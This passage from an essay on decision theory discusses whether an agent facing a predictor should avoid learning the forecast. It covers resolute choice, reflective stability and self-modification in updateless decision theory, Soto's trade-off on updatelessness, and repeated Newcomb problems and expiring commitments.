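| Resolute | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The naive agent does badly in the first column because it assumes that it will one-box whatever it finds, and so sees no harm in looking.

*Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) presents a related economic model of chosen ignorance. An agent gathers information and later acts on it, but its preferences may change in between. If it expects its later self to overreact to some information, it may choose not to acquire it. Drescher's agent, by contrast, wants money throughout, and only its beliefs change.

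A resolute agent gains nothing by avoiding information. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) argues that a decision maker should never pay to avoid information, because doing so is dominated by accepting the information, ignoring it and saving the fee. In Schwarz's exercise, the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the box unless the agent pays $100,000. A resolute one-boxer would let the predictor open the box, take only that box, and keep the $100,000.

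Philosophers disagree about whether resoluteness is rational. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You receive the money before you are due to drink, so drinking then would only make you ill. But if you know that you won't drink, you probably can't form the intention. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that a rational person would follow the way of deliberating that serves them best overall, and so would drink, but many others find this absurd.

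Michael Bratman's milder view is less useful to Drescher's agent. Bratman thinks that a rational planner should generally avoid abandoning a plan if they would later regret doing so. The person who never saves will regret it, but an agent that finds the box full and takes both boxes has $1,001,000 and no reason for regret. The agent needs Gauthier and McClennen's stronger view to justify one-boxing once it knows the forecast.

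### What each kind of agent needs in a program

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) models naive and sophisticated agents as programs. The sophisticated program has a fully accurate model of its future decisions, while the naive one assumes its future self will value the options as it does now. In Drescher's problem, a sophisticated program may also need to take an irreversible step, such as deleting its simulator.

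A resolute program has to store its policy and look it up when it acts, instead of comparing its options again. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* describes psychological feasibility as the fundamental problem for resolute choice. A program whose final step only looks up the stored policy has no temptation to overcome, but its designer must make sure that no other routine can rewrite the policy based on later beliefs.

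Planning is also harder for a resolute agent. A sophisticated agent can settle its last choice first and then work backwards one step at a time. A resolute agent may follow a plan whose last step looks worse by the time it gets there, so it has to compare whole plans.

### Whether the agent would replace itself

An agent is reflectively stable if it would not want to replace its way of deciding, given the chance. An agent can keep to its plans without being reflectively stable. In the discussion under Martín Soto's 2024 post, a commenter pointed out that a sophisticated agent never departs from its plan, because it plans only what it will do. Wei Dai replied that such an agent would still rewrite itself if it could. For example, before the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, it would want to become an agent that pays. Soto calls a decision theory stable if it always acts as its resolute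 version would.

Demski and colleagues similarly define an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self given the opportunity. They prove that UDT1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. For any such policy, another produces the same outward behaviour without the modification, and the two are worth the same if payoffs depend only on behaviour.

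Leong's short and long one-boxing programs show that the assumption about payoffs can fail in Drescher's problem. An agent with the longer program could gain by rewriting itself without changing its behaviour.

Demski and colleagues have another reason to be dissatisfied with the theorem. UDT1.1 chooses its responses to all observations in a single calculation, so its earlier self never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. UDT1.0, Dai's original version, chooses each response separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose a UDT1.0 agent must choose twice between pressing a red and a green button, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably pressed red the first time, it presses red again. An agent that foresaw this would want to become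 a UDT1.1 agent.

Demski and colleagues prove that UDT1.0 has no reason to modify itself if it faces no such coordination problems and several other conditions hold. For example, each modification may change only one response, and the agent must not underestimate the value of choices it hasn't yet worked out. They compare the second condition to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is. They have only conjectures about agents that are uncertain about logical facts, which include any agent that could decline to compute.

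Demski had asked the same question about policy selection in 2017. He imagined an agent that selects one policy for a whole series of decisions, and he set aside cases where someone rewards the agent for rewriting itself or where new code would run faster. Instead of replacing itself with a policy that runs about as fast, the agent's current policy could use the logical inductor to predict what the replacement would do, and do that. Demski therefore thought one could probably prove some kind of consistency over time, provided that policies' running time is limited.

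Demski didn't find this very satisfying, because the agent is locked into its policy. The policy may be able to identify a better one and copy it, but nothing guarantees this. He would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still be reflectively consistent, and he doubted that policy selection would provide one.

Suppose the agent has adopted "one-box whatever the later prices are", and later discovers that its predictor is Nesov's two-boxing rock. It still one-boxes and gets nothing. A policy with an exception for rocks would have earned it $1,000, but the early stage would have had to think of that exception in advance. If the agent could add exceptions later, whenever they looked profitable, it would also add "two-box if the large box is full", and a predictor that foresaw this would leave the box empty.

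### Soto's trade-off

Soto argues that this difficulty is fundamental. Suppose an agent might face a mugging that depends on the trillionth digit of pi. If it learns the digit and acts on it, it loses the strategic benefit of behaving the same way whether the digit is odd or even, but if it never uses the digit, it gives up whatever else the digit could help it do. The same tradeoff applies to every other fact it might learn.

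Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding what to use. If the procedure for deciding depends on the new information, that information has already influenced the agent's choice, and the strategic benefit is gone. If it doesn't, the agent is being updateless, and its choice about what to use is no better informed than before.

Soto allows an exception when the agent knows in advance exactly how a fact will be useful. If the only use for the digit is to answer a quiz host's question, the agent can plan to calculate it for the quiz, answer, and forget it. The trade-off returns with situations the agent hasn't foreseen, for which it needs a default. Suppose acting on later knowledge usually gains it $1,000, but in a fraction u of these situations costs it $999,000, as in Drescher's problem. Acting on later knowledge is then the better default if

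(1 − u) × $1,000 > u × $999,000,

which requires u to be below 0.1%. The early stage has to estimate u when it knows little about what it will face. Two agents that put u at 0.05% and 0.2% will adopt opposite defaults, and neither can correct its estimate later without letting new information back into the choice.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose earlier work on decision theory prompted Dai to develop UDT, objected to the idea that updatelessness means refusing to learn. He wrote that an updateless agent learns by reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it should "never need to remain ignorant of anything". The exception is an agent that someone else punishes specifically for having learned something.

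Soto agreed that an updateless agent may learn whatever it likes, and admitted caricaturing such agents as scared of information. The trade-off concerns whether the agent lets its actions depend on what it learns. Soto also shared the intuition that an agent should do what looked best in advance, but thought updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because of trapped priors.

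A prior is trapped when it leads the agent to ignore the evidence that would correct it. Suppose an agent starts out wrongly confident that others will exploit it if its choices depend on anything it learns about them, so it adopts a policy of ignoring such information. It may later find overwhelming evidence that its fear was mistaken, but under its policy it won't act on that evidence. One commenter replied that an updateless agent can adopt a policy of updating if that looks better. Soto agreed, but pointed out that the agent can't later change its mind about which way of updating is best.

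Yudkowsky is right that an agent doesn't need to avoid the forecast if it can keep to its policy. But this doesn't answer Soto, who worries about how good the policy is. In Drescher's problem, the agent knows the rules from the start and the right policy is simple, so a trapped prior is a small risk. The risk is much greater for an agent that has to settle its policy for everything it may encounter.

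Another commenter suggested that an agent be updateless about observations but not about calculations, so that it never has a reason to avoid thinking. Such an agent takes both boxes in Drescher's problem unless it has bound itself beforehand, and the commenter was willing to accept some losses of this kind. Soto doubted that there is a sharp distinction between calculations and observations, and warned that the agent might have to decide how to bind itself before it had done much thinking.

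### A slow learner guiding a fast one

Soto thinks that real agents are less rigid than this, and describes a version of policy selection in which the early stage keeps learning. A small agent recommends policies, and a large, fast agent follows them. Both learn, but the small agent learns much more slowly. If the small agent thinks paying the mugger is right, the large agent will pay for a long time, but the small agent may eventually change its mind. Soto believes that any problem this arrangement can't solve is unsolvable in principle.

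For example, suppose the agent's fast part needs an hour to simulate the predictor, and its slow part, which thinks a thousandth as fast, needs about six weeks. If the agent has to choose a box within a day, the slow part still recommends one-boxing, and a predictor that can follow the slow part fills the box. This works only if the fast part doesn't share its results. Otherwise, the slow part would know the forecast within the hour.

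The arrangement lets the agent abandon a bad policy, but it is less stable as a result. The slow agent can foresee that it may one day stop recommending payment, and given its present beliefs, it would rather prevent this. Soto accepts that only a completely updateless agent, which uses its current prior for every decision forever, would not want to bind itself.

### Meeting the predictor many times

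An agent that meets the predictor repeatedly might learn to one-box without any such arrangement. In the discussion under Finnveden's post, Vanessa Kosoy argued that an agent has to learn how the predictor behaves, which normally takes many rounds. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, any algorithm that learns from rewards (reinforcement learning) will settle on one-boxing because one-boxing is followed by money.

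Demski asked whether this would still happen with a predictor much slower than the agent. Kosoy answered that it depends on how the predictor forecasts. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent discovers that one-boxing for long enough gets the box filled, and settles on one-boxing. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code, the agent settles on two-boxing. Kosoy doubted that this second kind of problem is fair, and gave the half-serious example of a "predictor" that consists of a single instruction to defect, with a comment explaining that it defects only because it knows the agent will.

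When the predictor learns from past choices, the agent does not need to avoid working out the forecast. Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, and the agent values a dollar in the next round at δ dollars now. Taking both boxes gains $1,000 in this round but leaves the large box empty in the next, which costs the agent $1,000,000 × δ. One-boxing is therefore better whenever δ is above 0.001, even if the agent already knows the current forecast.

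Demski then considered an agent that discounts the future so heavily that the immediate $1,000 matters more. If the agent values money 1% less for each day it has to wait, the $1,000 matters more when the next round is at least 688 days away. Such an agent takes both boxes, but it wishes it had been a predictable one-boxer and would commit itself to one-boxing in the next round if it could.

Kosoy thought this agent should take both boxes. It cares more about the present than the future, and it gets what it wants. If it can make a commitment the predictor will see, it can take both boxes now and still find the large box full next time. Demski compared this to hyperbolic discounting, in which people's preferences reverse as a reward approaches. For example, someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but want the $100 when day 30 arrives.

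But the agent wants to bind its later self because the predictor will respond to the commitment, not because it discounts the future. An agent that discounts by the same percentage every day never reverses its preference between two fixed payments, so discounting alone gives it no reason to commit. It would want to commit even if it didn't discount at all and the next round were the last. This supports Demski's view that the problem isn't really about how much the agent values the future.

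Demski agreed that two-boxing is right for an agent that heavily discounts the future if the predictor's first forecast is fixed or random. But if the predictor can study the agent before the first round and forecast correctly, a predictable one-boxer earns more in that round too, however little it cares about later ones. Kosoy asked how the agent could know that the first forecast would be right. The agent might learn this by meeting many predictors one after another, but it would then also learn that one-boxing gets the box filled.

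The argument from future rounds also fails when the agent knows which round is the last. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, the agent reasons back from the last round to the first and takes both boxes every time. Over ten rounds, it gets $10,000 instead of $10,000,000.

### Regret and commitments that expire

Demski hoped that a better definition of regret would let a learner one-box without depending on future rounds. In learning theory, regret is the difference between what an agent earned and what the best alternative strategy would have earned. In Newcomb's problem, what the alternative would have earned depends on whether the forecasts would have been different under that strategy.

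| Agent | Regret per round if the forecasts stay the same | Regret per round if the forecasts follow the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-boxes | $1,000 | $0 |
| Always two-boxes | $0 | $999,000 |

A learner that minimises regret in the right-hand column will one-box. But to calculate that regret, it must already know that the forecasts follow its strategy, which Nesov denied and Kosoy thought an agent could learn only from experience. Measuring regret over policies therefore changes the agent's choice, but doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to measure regret that way.

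Kosoy also considered letting the agent make commitments, mainly to deal with counterfactual mugging. Demski worried that the agent would make foolish commitments before it had learned enough, and harm itself permanently. Kosoy replied that commitments would have to expire after a finite time. A temporary commitment suits a refusal to compute the forecast, because the refusal has to last only until the agent has taken its boxes.

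Demski agreed that expiring commitments usually work, except when agents race to commit before each other. Kosoy thought the agent might be able to choose how long each commitment lasts. Demski suggested it could name a time limit, or a time by which it would set one. But he saw the same difficulty here as in deciding when the early stage of policy selection should end.
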